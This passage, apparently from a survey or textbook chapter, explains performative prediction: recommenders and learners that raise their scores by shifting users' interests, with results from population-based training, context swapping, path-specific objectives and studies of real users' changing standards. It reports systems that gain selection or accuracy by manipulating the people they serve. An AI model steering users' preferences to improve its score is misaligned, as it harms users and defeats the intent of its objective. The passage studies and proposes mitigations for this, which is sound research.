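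This happened even when selection took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it is already receiving the benefit. Similarly, a copy of the recommender with $a = 0.5$ scores better even on a single day because it raised its users' interest the day before. An outer loop is not always necessary. In three of five runs, Q-learning that optimized only the current reward kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, because its current action was correlated with its previous one.

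One remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment, so that each one inherits the results of another's behaviour. Suppose two recommenders with $a = 0.5$ and $a = 0$ swap users every day. The first always receives users who saw no content the day before, and scores 1. The second receives users whose interest the first has raised, and scores 1.4. Selection now favours the second recommender, which ignores interest. In the tests, context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level without selection, although it remained as high as 20% in one setting with ten learners.

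Context swapping did not work in the simulated news recommender, where users became more interested in whatever topic the system showed them and visited more often if they liked the recommendations. In 20 trials with 20 learners each, population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. At equal accuracy, it changed interests more than ordinary training when accuracy was above about 60% and less when accuracy was lower, so a test on weak recommenders could have missed the problem.

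Farquhar and colleagues later reran this simulation with path-specific objectives and 100 random seeds. They changed the selection score to measure how well a recommender would have done if it had not altered users' preferences. All three ways of setting the default preferences slowed the drift, with similar accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it, because it also made the recommenders more accurate.

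None of the methods stopped the drift. Even random recommendations changed users' preferences, since the simulated users always grew fonder of what they saw. An accurate recommender also shows people the same topics more often. The paper therefore requires a delicate variable to be stable as well, meaning that ordinary behaviour not intended to influence it is unlikely to do harm. The paper describes this as hard to prove for any real system.

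### Retraining until nothing changes

Another line of research studies where repeated retraining leads. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges more interest, which makes default more likely. A model with parameters $\theta$ produces data with distribution $D(\theta)$, which they interpret as the result of intervening to set $\theta$. This is an equilibrium model of the loop between a prediction rule and its environment, because the same $\theta$ must produce the same distribution, whatever came before.

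A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model would do better on the data that the other model would produce. In their example, a coin's bias depends on a feature $X$, equal to −1 or 1, and on the forecast:

$$P(Y = 1) = \tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X, \qquad \text{forecast} = \tfrac12 + \theta X.$$

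Retraining replaces $\theta$ with $\mu + \varepsilon\theta$, so it settles at $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ plays the part that $ab$ plays for the recommender. Minimising the squared error over all models, including their effect on the coin, gives $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With $\mu = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$:

| Model | θ | Forecast for X = 1 | True probability | Average squared error |
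|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.143 | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| Optimal | 0.25 | 75% | 67.5% | 0.225 |

The optimal model exaggerates, because a stronger forecast makes the coin easier to predict. Retraining leads to the accurate model, whereas deploying many versions and keeping the one with the smallest error would lead to the exaggerating one. The same score therefore rewards manipulation under one training procedure but not the other. The accurate model still influences the coin, since $\theta$ would be only 0.1 if forecasts had no effect.

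Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the data change little enough when the model changes. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Under similar conditions, stable models, which retraining leaves unchanged, lie close to optimal ones.

Outside those conditions, they can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods that look for a stable model converge to the worst possible one. The coin behaves this way if $\mu = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 0.8$, with $\theta$ between −0.6 and 0.6. Each retraining shrinks $\theta$ by a fifth, so the forecast moves toward 50% and the coin moves toward being fair, where it is hardest to predict. Reaching an equilibrium therefore doesn't show that an agent has achieved what its score rewards.

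*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, describes repeated retraining as the foundational way to reach a stable model and lists variants that prevent large jumps between versions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves the much broader result that any online learning algorithm whose average regret goes to zero converges to performative stability, and applies it to recommender systems, among others. Regret compares the learner with the best fixed model on the data that actually arrived, not on the data that a different model would have produced. An algorithm that only keeps regret low therefore isn't rewarded for steering its users, although a developer who chooses among such algorithms by their long-run results may still reward steering.

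### Measurements of real users

The assumption that the same model always produces the same reactions is doubtful for people. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyses votes from a website where users compare anonymous answers from two language models and can reject both as bad. To separate changes in users from changes in models, it follows pairs in which neither model changed. The share of "both are bad" votes on these pairs still rose every month:

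| Language of the prompt | Votes | Average share | Rise per month, in percentage points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 31,229 | 15.8% | 3.75 (0.67) |
| Chinese | 132,682 | 18.6% | 2.38 (0.33) |
| Russian | 113,583 | 19.0% | 1.78 (0.31) |
| English | 716,620 | 17.2% | 1.53 (0.15) |

Changes to the website do not seem to explain the trend. Most major changes had small and statistically insignificant effects, and the significant ones reduced the share of such votes. The paper attributes the rise to higher standards. In terms of the mechanised graph, the users' mechanism changed while the models' rules stayed the same.

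The trend alone does not show why standards rose. If people became pickier because they had used better models, an arrow runs from developers' training choices to users' standards, and Kenton and colleagues' condition for trusting an ordinary influence diagram fails. A developer who trains on such votes would then raise the standards it is trying to meet as its models improve. If standards rose for unrelated reasons, the developer would still have to retrain, but there would be no loop.

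*PRISM-X* (2026) examines the other direction, from people's preferences to the models they use. Its participants had given feedback on language models in an earlier study, PRISM. In four conversations on different kinds of topic, each participant compared four models side by side: one without personalisation, one fine-tuned on everybody's earlier preferences, one fine-tuned with weights for that person's own preferences, and one given personalised instructions. Participants ranked the models by preference and by how likely each seemed to have knowledge of their preferences.

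The researchers recorded these judgements before the conversations with the four models diverged. This makes the comparison fair, because every model responds to the same person at the same point, but it also excludes the models' influence on the participants from the measurement. In the running example, the design tests whether content follows interest (the coefficient $a$). To estimate $b$ as well, researchers could randomly assign people to one of the models for several weeks and then measure their preferences again.
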